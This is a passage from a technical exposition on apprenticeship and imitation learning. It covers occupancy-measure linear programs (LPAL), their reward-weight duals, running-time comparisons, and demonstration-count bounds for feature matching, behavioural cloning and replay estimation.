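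Written out, the stationary policy is

π(a|s) = Σ_j λ_j y_j(s) π_j(a|s) / Σ_j λ_j y_j(s),

where y_j(s) is the number of discounted visits π_j makes to s. Each component's action probabilities count in proportion to how often that component gets to the state. It is tempting to leave out y_j(s) and just average the action probabilities in each state, but this generally gives a different value.

The petrol station example from the first section shows the difference. Suppose the lottery tosses one coin at the start to choose between always turning left and always turning right. With γ = 0.9, the junction reached by turning left gets 0.45 discounted visits, all from the always-left policy, so the formula gives probability 1 to turning left there. Likewise, it gives probability 1 to turning right at the junction on the right. The converted policy tosses a coin at the first junction, repeats its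 first turn at the second, and always reaches the station. Averaging the action probabilities gives a coin toss at every junction, and the car reaches the station half of the time.

The value of a policy isn't a concave function of its action probabilities, since the average of two perfect policies can be a bad one. This makes it harder to search over policies directly. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) makes the same point about MDPs with extra constraints, which are nonconvex in the policy but are linear programs in the occupancy measure.

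With a single state, every policy visits it equally often, so simple averaging is correct. Averaging therefore turns the lottery that matched the expert at (5,3) into the expert's own policy. The conversion preserves averages but not the spread between runs.

Syed and colleagues first used the conversion to modify MWAL. Their version, MWAL-Dual, solves a linear program to find each best response and its occupancy measure, then converts the average of the occupancy measures into one stationary policy, with the same guarantee as MWAL. The conversion works just as well on the mixtures from Abbeel and Ng's algorithms.

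### One program for the whole problem

The same constraints can express the game from the previous section without any iterations. The learner wants the policy with the largest possible smallest lead over the expert. Syed and colleagues' LPAL, short for linear programming apprenticeship learning, introduces one more unknown, g, for the smallest lead:

maximise g subject to

g ≤ Σ φ_i(s,a) x(s,a) − μ̂_E,i for every feature i,

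and the Bellman flow constraints,

where μ̂_E is the estimate of the expert's feature expectations. The smallest of several leads is not a linear function of x, but requiring g to be no greater than each lead is a set of linear constraints, and maximising g pushes it up to the smallest one. The program has |S||A| + 1 unknowns, |S| equations and k inequalities, besides the requirement that x can't be negative. LPAL returns the policy x(s,a)/Σ_a x(s,a).

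The guarantee follows in three steps. Suppose each entry of μ̂_E is within ε of the true value.

1. Some policy leads the true expert by at least v* on every feature. It leads the estimate by at least v* − ε, and its occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints. The program's best g is therefore at least v* − ε.
2. By the converse proved above, the returned policy really has the occupancy measure that the program found. Its total for each feature is therefore at least μ̂_E,i + g, which is at least μ_E,i + v* − 2ε.
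3. The true weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the same bound holds for the weighted average: V(learner) ≥ V(expert) + v* − 2ε.

MWAL's guarantee has a further error term that shrinks only with more iterations. LPAL has no such term, apart from the solver's numerical tolerance. The flow constraints also give a shorter proof that v* ≥ 0, because the expert's occupancy measure satisfies them.

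In the three-action example, the unknowns are x_A, x_B and x_C. The single flow equation is

x_A + x_B + x_C = 1 + 0.9 (x_A + x_B + x_C),

so the occupancies sum to 10. The expert at (5,3) gives the constraints g ≤ x_A − 5 and g ≤ x_B − 3. Adding them gives 2g ≤ x_A + x_B − 8, which is at most 2, so g is at most 1. It can equal 1 only if x_C = 0 and both constraints are tight, which gives occupancies of 6, 4 and 0. MWAL reached the same answer as a lottery over always-A and always-B.

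Other choices of objective give the other methods. If the learner minimises the Euclidean distance between Σ φ(s,a) x(s,a) and μ̂_E, the problem has a quadratic objective and the same linear constraints. Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* that this is Abbeel and Ng's matching problem as a single program. Designers can also add their own requirements. For instance, a limit on the expected number of collisions is one more linear inequality in x, but a standard MDP solver cannot handle it directly.

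### The reward weights hidden in the dual

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual of LPAL has a number u(s) for each state and a weight w_i for each feature:

minimise Σ p₀(s) u(s) − w·μ̂_E subject to

u(s) ≥ w·φ(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) u(s′) for every pair, w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1.

For a fixed w, the smallest possible u is the optimal value of each state under the reward w·φ. The objective is then the expert's shortfall under w, which the dual minimizes. Minimizing this shortfall is the adversary's side of the game, so in the example the dual returns the adversary's best weights, (½,½), with u = 5.

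*Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) shows that the learned policy is always optimal under these weights. If the expert is optimal for the true reward, the dual solutions are exactly the allowed weights under which the expert is optimal. LPAL produces a reward function as a by-product, but the ambiguity described in the first section remains. For an expert that always plays A, any weights with w₁ ≥ ½ solve the dual. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the same set of occupancy measures to study which rewards are compatible with an imperfect expert.

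### Running times

Syed and colleagues timed LPAL against three versions of MWAL on gridworlds like Abbeel and Ng's, varying the size of the grid and the number of regions. They supplied the expert's exact feature expectations. The table gives the average time in seconds, over ten trials, to find a policy worth at least 95 percent of the expert's value. It leaves out the MWAL version based on value iteration, which was slower than the one based on policy iteration in every test. (Value iteration and policy iteration are the two standard ways to solve an MDP.)

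| Grid | Features | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL | Quickest MWAL ÷ LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 5.78 | 46.99 | 1.46 | 4.0 |
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 85.26 | 3,651.70 | 30.52 | 2.8 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,469.56 | 29,988.85 | 588.60 | 2.5 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 35.33 | 791.61 | 8.62 | 4.1 |
| 48 × 48 | 576 | 352.15 | 847.38 | 16.33 | 22 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402.10 | 1,128.32 | 11.14 | 101 |

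With 64 features, LPAL was between 2.5 and 7 times as fast as the quickest MWAL version. Its advantage grew with the number of features but not with the size of the grid. The policy-iteration version of MWAL has to evaluate every new policy separately on every feature, so on the 48 by 48 grid its time rose fortyfold as the number of features went from 64 to 2,304. MWAL-Dual gets the feature totals directly from the occupancy measure, so extra features add little to its running time, and with 2,304 features it was the quickest MWAL version. But it calls the linear programming solver in every iteration, and Syed and colleagues suspected that the overhead of these calls took up most of its running time.

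LPAL's running time eventually fell as features were added. Syed and colleagues suggest that the extra constraints may make the program easier to solve. The hundredfold speedup appears in the last row, where there is one feature for every cell and the features no longer simplify the problem, so the smaller speedup is probably more typical. The times come from a desktop computer and a Matlab package of 2008, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times.

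### Ties

LPAL did worse than MWAL in the 2008 driving test from the previous section, which used three experts, each optimal for one feature. Both methods matched the expert when the true reward was the feature for which that expert was optimal. The table gives the average values under random reward weightings.

| Expert | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second | Expert's value | MWAL | LPAL |
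|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" | Fast | 1.1 | 10 | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| "Avoid" | Slow | 0 | 10 | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| "Road" | Slow | 1.1 | 0 | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

LPAL beat the experts by 7, 15 and 8 percent, much less than MWAL did. MWAL averaged nearly 10 with two of the experts, which is too high if the weights summed to 1 and were equal on average. The largest possible value is 10 for speed and 5 for each of the other two features, so no policy could then average more than 6.67. Syed and colleagues probably drew each weight separately between 0 and 1, which would make the best possible average 10. The scale of the weights doesn't affect the comparison between the algorithms.

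The two algorithms have the same guarantee, so the difference must come from something the guarantee doesn't cover. Syed and colleagues describe it as a failure to break ties well. Suppose the expert in the three-action example always plays A, so that its feature expectations are (10,0), and that there is a fourth action D with features (1,1), so that always playing D gives (10,10). D is as good as A on the first feature and better on the second, so there is never a reason to play A.

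No policy can collect more than 10 of the first feature, so the smallest lead over this expert is at most zero. Any mix of A and D collects exactly 10 of the first feature and at least as much of the second as the expert, so its smallest lead is zero. Therefore v* = 0, and every such mix is optimal, including always playing A. Once g reaches zero, a larger lead on the second feature does not increase the objective. The solver determines which of these policies LPAL returns.

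MWAL always returns D because its weights start positive and the multiplicative update never makes one zero, so w₂ > 0 in every iteration. D is then worth 10(w₁ + w₂) = 10, while A is worth only 10w₁. If the true weights are (½,½), MWAL's policy is worth 10, whereas a solver could return A, which is worth 5.

The driving experts have the same structure. With the fast expert, for example, all policies that drive at top speed and do no worse on the other two features are tied.

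A second linear program can break such ties by fixing g at its optimal value and maximising the sum of the leads over all features. In the example, this gives D. In general, no other policy can collect at least as much of every feature and more of some feature, because such a policy would also satisfy the constraints and have a larger sum. Syed and colleagues didn't test this second program. They suggested borrowing techniques for computing robust strategies in games, and otherwise recommended MWAL when the expert is likely to be far from optimal for the true reward.

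### Large state spaces

LPAL has an unknown for every state-action pair. If ten quantities with ten levels each describe a state, there are ten billion states, and the program is too large to write down. Planning with a known reward has the same difficulty. *Efficient Planning in Large MDPs with Weak Linear Function Approximation* (2020) describes two standard remedies. The first restricts u to weighted sums of a few chosen functions, which leaves few unknowns but still one constraint per state-action pair. The second also replaces the constraints with a small number of positive combinations of them.

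*Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2022; earlier workshop version, 2019) instead restricts the occupancy measure x to weighted sums of a few basis tables, so the learner has only a few numbers to learn. The learner minimises the sum of the absolute gaps between its feature expectations and the expert's, which is the right distance when each reward weight can be anything between −1 and 1.

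Most such sums violate the flow constraints or have negative entries. The method therefore adds a penalty to the objective, equal to the total violation multiplied by 1/ε. At each step it draws one random state-action pair and one random state, uses them to estimate the gradient of the objective, and takes a small step against it. Finally, it averages the weights from all steps and divides by the state totals as before, treating negative entries as zero.

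The resulting policy's true occupancy measure differs from the table it came from, but by a limited amount. Summed over all pairs, the difference is at most

(2 · total of the negative entries + total flow violation) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, violations are thus magnified ten- to twentyfold. Given enough steps and demonstrations, the final guarantee holds with high probability for every table in the restricted family. The learner's feature gap is at most the gap of that table's policy, plus a constant times ε, plus the table's violation multiplied by more than 1/ε. A table with a total violation of 0.05 adds at least 5 to the bound when ε = 0.01, so the guarantee is weak unless the basis contains a good policy whose table satisfies the constraints almost exactly.

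The number of steps grows as 1/ε⁴ and doesn't depend directly on the number of states. It does depend on how well the random draws match the basis tables, and a poor match in a large state space can make the number of steps very large. The theorem also requires 32k² log(4k/δ)/((1 − γ)ε²) demonstrations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives (1 − γ)² in the denominator, so with γ = 0.9 the theorem should require ten times as many demonstrations. Kamoutsi and colleagues report no experiments for this method.

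Their 2021 method keeps LPAL's objective, so it can still outperform the expert. It combines the program and its dual into one function of x, u and w, which it minimises over x and maximises over u and w. Both x and u are weighted sums of chosen basis functions. Each iteration simulates three transitions and makes a small update to all three sets of weights, using a multiplicative rule like MWAL's for x and w. Unlike MWAL, the method never solves an MDP.

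With q basis tables for x, the method needs on the order of

β² q log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

iterations, where β ≥ 2 limits the size of u, and 8 log(4k/δ)/ε² demonstrations. Here ε refers to values multiplied by 1 − γ. The learner then does at least as well as the expert plus v*, minus ε and an approximation error. With β = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a hundred basis tables, that comes to about four million iterations before constants and logarithms, though each is cheap. The approximation error contains the factor 2/(1 − γ) and depends on how well the basis functions represent the best policy's occupancy measure and the value function of the learned policy. Nobody knows the learned policy in advance, so the basis has to be good for the values of poor policies too, unless it satisfies a further technical condition. Kamoutsi and colleagues tested the method only on a small MDP.

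### Linear dynamics

Viano and colleagues avoid most of the approximation error by assuming a linear MDP, in which both the reward and the next-state probabilities are linear in the features. This is much stronger than assuming only a linear reward, because any two state-action pairs with the same features must lead to the same distribution over next states. Abbeel and Ng's driving features leave out the traffic in the other lanes, so two situations that differ only in that traffic would need to have the same distribution over next states. A designer would need many more features to make the assumption true.

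Under this assumption, their algorithm improves the policy in steps, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous policy. At each step it finds the reward weights and the values of all actions together by solving one smooth concave problem, whereas adversarial methods alternate between them. A second version penalises distance from the expert's occupancy measure instead and learns from recordings alone.

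Their guarantees still needed a condition on how well the features cover the state space. *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024) removes conditions of this kind. Up to logarithms of other quantities, its algorithm comes within 2ε of the expert using

k³ log|A| / ((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴) sampled transitions and 2k log(2k) / ((1 − γ)²ε²) demonstrations.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first figure is 10¹² times k³ log|A|. This is far more than any real experiment could reach, although such worst-case bounds are usually very pessimistic.

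Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, obtained a better rate for reinforcement learning in linear MDPs. Their bound on the total loss over N sampled transitions is of order √(k³N/(1 − γ)^3.5), so the average loss falls to ε after about k³/((1 − γ)^3.5 ε²) transitions. For the same γ and ε, this is about 300,000 times k³, although average loss during learning isn't quite the same measure as the quality of the final policy. The bound holds even if an adversary changes the reward during learning, which lets them apply the method to imitation, where the reward weights change in every round.

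## How many demonstrations are needed

The guarantees so far mostly assumed that the expert's feature expectations μ_E were known. In practice, the learner has only an estimate μ̂_E, the average over m recorded runs. An expert's time is often expensive, so it is useful to know how large m must be for the learner's value to come within ε of the expert's.

### Averaging feature totals

Abbeel and Ng answer this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value. If m independent measurements all lie between 0 and 1, their average misses the expected value by more than τ with probability at most

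2 exp(−2mτ²).

With features between 0 and 1, a discounted feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ gives a value between 0 and 1. For each feature, the probability that the average of these scaled totals differs from its expected value by more than τ is at most 2 exp(−2mτ²). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the k averages is off by more than τ is at most the sum of these bounds, 2k exp(−2mτ²).

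Abbeel and Ng allow half of ε for the error in the estimate and the other half for the algorithm's stopping distance. The Euclidean distance between μ̂_E and μ_E is at most √k times the largest gap in any one feature, so it is at most ε/2 if every feature total is accurate to ε/(2√k). On the rescaled measurements this means τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Setting 2k exp(−2mτ²) equal to the permitted failure probability δ and solving for m gives

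m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,750 demonstrations for the two features of the three-action example and about 100,000 for 64 features. Most of the increase comes from the factor k, the number of features, because each feature's expectation must be estimated √k times as accurately, which takes k times as many demonstrations.

### Removing the factor k

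In Syed and Schapire's game, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so an error in the estimate changes the learner's lead over the expert by at most the largest error in any single feature. Each feature total therefore only needs to be accurate to some ε′, without the √k.

The error in the estimate counts twice, as it did for the linear program, and the error from stopping after finitely many iterations takes a third share, so ε′ = ε/3 if there are no other errors. Syed and Schapire's features lie between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide, which weakens Hoeffding's inequality to 2 exp(−mτ²/2). With τ = (1 − γ)ε′, the union bound gives

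m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm. For the same γ, ε and δ, the bound is about 7,900 demonstrations for two features and 14,000 for 64. It is larger than Abbeel and Ng's for small k only because of its constants. The linear program has no iteration error, so it can use ε′ = ε/2, which reduces the bound for two features to about 3,500.

Syed and Schapire wrote that they believed the saving applied to the projection algorithm too, citing a conversation with Abbeel. It does, at least when some mixture of policies can achieve the estimate μ̂_E. Suppose the algorithm stops at a mixture whose feature expectations μ̄ are within ε/2 of μ̂_E. For any w with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1,

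|w·(μ̄ − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ̄ − μ̂_E‖₂ + ‖w‖₁ ‖μ̂_E − μ_E‖∞ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2,

provided that every feature total in the estimate is accurate to ε/2. That takes

m ≥ 2/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, which is Abbeel and Ng's bound without the k.

| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire | Matching, without the factor k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,750 | 7,900 | 880 |
| 64 | 100,000 | 14,000 | 1,570 |

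If no policy can match the estimated feature expectations, the algorithm converges to the nearest achievable point in Euclidean distance, and the √k factor can reappear. Minimising the largest gap in any single feature instead avoids this, and can be done with a linear program.

### Recordings that stop

The discounted totals run over infinitely many steps, but a recording has to end. If it ends after T steps, the missing part of each feature total is at most γᵀ/(1 − γ). Abbeel and Ng note that this falls to ε_T after log_γ(ε_T(1 − γ)) steps, which is 44 for γ = 0.9 and ε_T = 0.1. Syed and Schapire use the slightly longer

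T ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · ln(1/(ε_T(1 − γ))),

which gives 47 steps.

Truncation adds 2ε_T to the error, which leaves less of ε for other sources of error. With two features and 47 steps per run, truncation raises the number of demonstrations needed from 7,900 to about 12,300. With 70 steps, ε_T is 0.01 and the number is about 8,200. Longer recordings reduce the number needed because the truncation error shrinks exponentially with T.

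### How pessimistic the bounds are

None of these bounds depends on the number of states or actions. The learner estimates only k averages from the demonstrations and gets everything else from the known transition probabilities. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread between runs, in which a feature total is either 0 or 1/(1 − γ) with equal probability. An expert who tosses one coin at the start and then plays always-A or always-B comes close to this spread. The totals of the first section's expert at (5,3) vary much less between runs than those of the lottery with the same averages. A normal approximation suggests that about 27 recordings of this expert are enough to estimate both average totals to within 0.5 with 95 percent confidence,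 while about 500 are needed for the lottery. The bound gives 880, which is less than twice the number needed for the lottery but more than thirty times the number for this expert.

In the 2004 experiments, too, a few demonstrations were enough on the grids, where Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 100,000 to guarantee a value within a tenth of the largest possible total. For the fifteen driving features the bound requires about 19,000, but they used one two-minute recording for each style. A recording of that length covers many separate encounters with other cars, which probably helped to average out variation in the traffic. The bound doesn't reflect this because it is stated in terms of the number of runs.

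### Cloning as classification

Behavioural cloning needs only a classifier that predicts the expert's action, not reward features, transition probabilities or an MDP solver. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010), Syed and Schapire worked out how much the learner's value falls when the classifier makes mistakes.

The analysis covers tasks that last exactly T steps, with rewards between 0 and R_max per step and no discounting. The learner trains one classifier for each step. The state-action pairs from different runs at step t are independent samples from the same distribution, so standard classification theory applies. The resulting deterministic policy disagrees with the expert's action with probability at most η at each step, measured in the states the expert visits. But once the learner has made a mistake, it may be in a state that the expert would rarely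 reach, where η does not bound its error rate.

If the expert is deterministic, the chance of at least one disagreement in a run is at most ηT by the union bound. A run with a disagreement loses at most T·R_max, so the gap is at most ηT²R_max.

An expert who randomises is harder to handle, because the learner may disagree with it either by choosing an action the expert rarely takes or by choosing the expert's usual action when the expert happens to do something else. Syed and Schapire separate these cases with a threshold η₁. A state is good if the expert takes the learner's action there with probability at least 1 − η₁. At each step, the expert is in a good state with probability at least 1 − η/η₁, since otherwise the total error would exceed η.

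Now define an intermediate policy that follows the expert in good states and the learner in all others. The intermediate policy differs from the expert only in states that are rare under the expert, so it loses at most (η/η₁)T²R_max. The learner differs from the intermediate policy by at most a probability of η₁ in any state, and so loses at most a further η₁T²R_max. The sum is smallest at η₁ = √η, which gives

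V(learner) ≥ V(expert) − 2√η T²R_max.

Halving the gap requires dividing the error rate by four.

The bound is better for an expert that is nearly optimal. Suppose an optimal expert tosses a coin between two actions in every state. No deterministic learner can get the error rate below a half, but both actions must be optimal, so the learner loses nothing by always choosing one of them. In general, write Δ for the amount by which a policy falls short of the optimal value. Syed and Schapire prove that

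V(learner) ≥ V(expert) − 4ηT³R_max − Δ(expert).

The proof again uses the intermediate policy. Imagine a policy that takes the learner's action with probability 1 − η₁ at each step, and otherwise takes the best action available, assuming that the intermediate policy takes over afterwards. This does at least as well as the intermediate policy. With probability at least 1 − η₁T it behaves exactly like the learner for the whole run, and the rest of the time it can't do better than optimal. Choosing η₁ = 1/(2T) gives

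V(intermediate) ≤ ½V(learner) + ½V(optimal),

so the learner's shortfall is at most twice the intermediate policy's. The intermediate policy's shortfall is at most Δ(expert) + 2ηT³R_max, and doubling this and subtracting the expert's own shortfall gives the result.

The term 4ηT³ is smaller than 2√η T² whenever η is below 1/(4T²), the only range where the bound with √η is smaller than the largest possible total reward, T·R_max. With T = 10, R_max = 1 and η = 0.0001, for instance, the two terms are 0.4 and 2. But the bound with T³ also includes a loss of Δ(expert), which remains even if the classifier is as good as possible. If η falls in proportion to 1/m, a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations from an arbitrary expert, but on the order of 1/ε from an optimal one.

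For the expert at (5,3), the best deterministic clone always plays A and is wrong half of the time, so both bounds are vacuous. Under w = (0,1), this clone earns nothing, while the expert earns 3. A clone that copied the expert's action frequencies would do much better.

### What any algorithm needs

These guarantees are for particular algorithms, and a better one might need fewer demonstrations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies the smallest gap that any algorithm can guarantee. Tasks again last T steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 that can be any function of state, action and time. The expert's policy may also change from step to step. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) improved one of the lower bounds. The table gives the bounds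 on the expected gap for a deterministic expert, without constants. "Lower bound" means that for every algorithm there is some problem on which its gap is at least that large.

| What the learner has | Best guarantee | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | \|S\|T²/m | \|S\|T²/m |
| An expert to question during m runs | \|S\|T²/m | \|S\|T²/m |
| Recordings and the transition probabilities | the smaller of T√(\|S\|/m) and \|S\|T^(3/2)/m | \|S\|T/m, and T^(3/2)/m for three or more states |

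Cloning achieves the guarantee in the first row. One recorded visit to a state at a given step shows which action a deterministic expert takes there, so the clone errs only in states that no recording contains at that step. A state that the expert visits with probability p is missing from all m recordings with probability (1 − p)^m. The probability that the expert visits the state and no recording contains it is therefore p(1 − p)^m, which is at most 1/(em), where e is about 2.72. Summing over all states gives a probability of at most |S|/(em) that the expert is in an unrecorded state at each step. Since one mistake can lose the reward for every remaining step, the total loss over T steps is of order |S|T²/m.

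The matching lower bound uses a problem in which the learner can't recover from a mistake. In an unrecorded state, the learner knows neither the expert's action nor where any action leads, and a wrong choice loses the reward for all the remaining steps. The bound holds even if the expert is optimal. This is consistent with Syed and Schapire's result. Near-optimality helped there by making the expert's randomness harmless, and the expert here is already deterministic.

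Several methods, of which DAgger is the best known, let the learner act and then ask what the expert would have done in the states the learner reaches. Perhaps more surprisingly, this does not improve the worst case (second row), because the learner still reaches some states for the first time when it is too late to ask.

Knowing the transition probabilities helps because the learner can plan how to recover from a mistake. For three or more states, the dependence on T and m in the last row is settled, but the dependence on the number of states is not, since the guarantee of |S|T^(3/2)/m is larger than both lower bounds. With two states, Rajaraman and colleagues show that T log T/m is achievable, so the T^(3/2) dependence is unavoidable only with three or more states.

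The lower bound uses a problem with four states. At each step, a run in state 1 has a 1/m chance of moving to state 2 and otherwise stays there. One action in state 2 leads to state 3, which gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, and the other leads to state 4, which gives no reward. The expert's choice in state 2 may differ from step to step. With m recordings, each step has about one recorded visit to state 2 on average, so about 37 percent of steps have none, and the learner doesn't know the expert's choice at those steps. Each missing choice affects the expert's chance of being in state 3 by about 1/m. If the choices are like independent coin tosses, their errors partly cancel, and after T steps the uncertainty in that chance is about √T/m rather than T/m. Adding this up over the steps at which state 3 gives a reward makes the uncertainty in the expert's total reward about T^(3/2)/m.

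This expert is not optimal, since it sometimes chooses the worthless state. If the learner can assume that the expert is optimal for the true reward, the four-state problem becomes easier, with a gap of order T log(mT)/m. For three-state problems that give a reward only at the last step, the 2021 paper gives an algorithm whose gap is about 1/m, regardless of the task's length. The paper leaves open whether something similar holds for all problems. If the learner does not know the transition probabilities, however, having an optimal expert does not improve the worst case.

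The 2021 paper also compares learning from demonstrations with learning from rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses rewards but no expert, the smallest achievable gap from the best total reward after m runs is of order √(T³|S||A|/m). With 100 states, four actions and 100 steps, getting within 1 of the best total takes about 400 million runs, ignoring constant factors. Cloning gets within 1 of the expert's total with about a million demonstrations.

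### Why averaging is slower than cloning

If the learner matches how often the expert visits every state-action pair, the first guarantee in the table's last row applies, with a gap of order T√(|S|/m). This bound grows more slowly with T and |S| than the bound for cloning, but it also shrinks more slowly with m. The reason is that the learner must estimate visit frequencies, and the error in those estimates shrinks only like 1/√m, while cloning a deterministic expert doesn't require estimating frequencies.

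Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, prove that matching can be this slow. Their example has two states. The expert's action leads to either one with equal probability, and the expert then stays there for the rest of the run. One state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none. Suppose that 55 out of 100 recordings happen to end in the state without reward. A cloning learner has seen the expert's action in both states and copies it, so it performs exactly as well as the expert. A matching learner tries to reproduce the 55 percent, but the expert's action would lead to the state without reward only 50 percent of the time. It can get closer to 55 by sometimes choosing an action that the expert never takes, which loses about 5 percent of the reward. Sampling errors like this one are of size 1/√m, so the loss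 is of order T/√m.

Cloning fails in another of their examples. At each step, the expert's action leads to one of many states at random, and the recordings don't cover all of them. In an uncovered state, a clone has no recorded action to copy, while a matching learner takes the expert's usual action because it leads back to the recorded states.

Replay estimation combines the two methods. It extends the 2020 paper's MIMIC-MD algorithm, which achieves the guarantees in the table's last row. Replay estimation works as follows.

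1. Split the recordings into two halves and train a clone on the first half.
2. Run the clone many times in a simulator. Use these runs to estimate the expert's frequencies for as long as the clone has stayed in states where it knows the expert's action.
3. Use the second half of the recordings to estimate the frequencies for everything that happens after a run has left those states.
4. Add the two estimates and find the policy that matches the total.

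In the two-state example, the learner can run the expert's action in the simulator as many times as it likes instead of relying on 100 recordings, and the split comes out very close to 50 to 50.

The recordings are now needed only to estimate a rare part of the expert's behaviour. With m samples, the total error in estimating the frequencies of |S| outcomes that together have probability q is about √(|S|q/m). Plain matching has q = 1 at every step. With the clone, q is the probability that the run has already left the covered states, which is at most of order |S|t/m after t steps. The error at step t is then at most about |S|√t/m, and summing over T steps gives a total of order |S|T^(3/2)/m.

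The table compares how many demonstrations the three methods need for each gap on a problem with 100 states and 100 steps. The numbers come from the formulas, with constants left out.

| Gap (out of a total reward of 100) | Cloning | Matching | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Matching needs fewer demonstrations than cloning if a gap of more than one step's reward is acceptable, and more if it isn't. The hybrid is never worse than either. Picking the better of cloning and matching wouldn't achieve this. Swamy and colleagues point out that both can fail on a problem that starts with a coin toss, where one outcome leads to a task on which cloning fails and the other to a task on which matching fails.

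In large problems, a learner can't tell exactly which states the recordings cover. Swamy and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a weight between 0 and 1 that is high where the clone is probably right. One practical way to set the weight is to train several clones from different starting points and lower it where they disagree. Swamy and colleagues recover the T^(3/2)/m rate for clones that choose actions by a linear rule, under conditions on how clearly the rule separates the actions. In one of their simulated control experiments, every version of replay estimation came close to the expert, while plain matching made hardly any progress. Replay estimation also improved on matching for a simulated walker and hopper with added noise.

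Feature matching avoids part of this problem because it estimates k totals instead of a frequency for each state. This replaces the √|S| in the error with √(log k), a big improvement if the reward is linear in a few features. The 1/√m factor remains, but replay estimation could reduce it here too, since the learner knows the transition probabilities.

### Cloning over long tasks

The T² in the bound for cloning suggests that it copes badly with long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this depends on the policies the learner considers. They train the clone by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Let Π be a finite set of policies that contains the expert's, and let R be the largest possible total reward of a run. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability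 at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/m.

T doesn't appear explicitly in the bound. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R = T and the gap grows linearly with T, as long as the size of Π doesn't also grow. In practice it usually doesn't, because a neural network or a stationary policy applies the same rule at every step. If the policy can be completely different at each step, ln|Π| is T|S|ln|A| and the bound is again of order T², which agrees with the 2020 results.

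The usual argument for T² multiplies the error per step by the number of steps to get the chance of a mistake in a run, which is too pessimistic if the mistakes are concentrated in a few runs. Suppose one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the others have no mistakes. The error per step and the chance of a mistake in a run are then both 1 percent, but the usual argument puts the second at T percent. Foster and colleagues therefore work with whole runs. Maximum likelihood estimates the distribution of runs with an error of order ln(|Π|/δ)/m, whatever their length. For a deterministic expert, this error controls the chance that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a run. That chance is the same whether the expert or the learner chooses the actions, because their runs are identical until the first disagreement. The learner loses at most R on a run with a disagreement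 and nothing on any other run.

This dependence on T and m is also tight. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm has an expected gap of order T/m, even if it can question the expert, knows the dynamics and loses at most 1 from any single wrong action.

The fast rate depends on the expert being deterministic. For one that randomises, the bound becomes approximately

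σ√(ln(|Π|/δ)/m) + R ln(|Π|/δ)/m, up to constants and a logarithm,

where σ measures how much the expert's own random choices change its expected reward, and is never more than R. Foster and colleagues prove that the 1/√m is unavoidable. Rajaraman and colleagues had shown in 2020 that a clone which copies the expert's frequencies has an expected gap of order |S|T² log m/m, even if the expert randomises. The two results measure different things. Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin between an action that pays 1 and one that pays nothing, in a task that lasts one step. The clone's frequency is as likely to be too high as too low, so its average gap over all possible sets of recordings is zero. But with any particular set, it is typically off by about 1/(2√m). Someone who has only one set of recordings will care more about the second figure.

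Foster and colleagues tested their prediction with a simulated walker and the Atari game *BeamRider*, scaling the rewards so that the total didn't grow with task length. The gap didn't grow significantly with longer tasks. The learner had the same neural network architecture as the expert, so Π certainly contained the expert's policy. If Π doesn't contain it, and the best policy in Π still makes some errors at each step, the standard bound for cloning again multiplies those errors by T.

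Foster and colleagues' bound also allows a comparison with feature matching on the 2004 grids, where the expert is deterministic and stationary. There are 4^16,384 such policies, so ln|Π| is about 22,700. For a gap of at most a tenth of the largest possible total, with 95 percent confidence, the bound for cloning is about 1.8 million demonstrations, and the bound for matching 64 features without the factor k is 1,570. Cloning's bound grows with 1/ε and matching's with 1/ε², so cloning's is smaller only for gaps below about 0.01 percent of the total. Cloning's bound would be much lower if a short rule described the expert's policy, because Π could then be much smaller.

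## Learning without a known model of the environment

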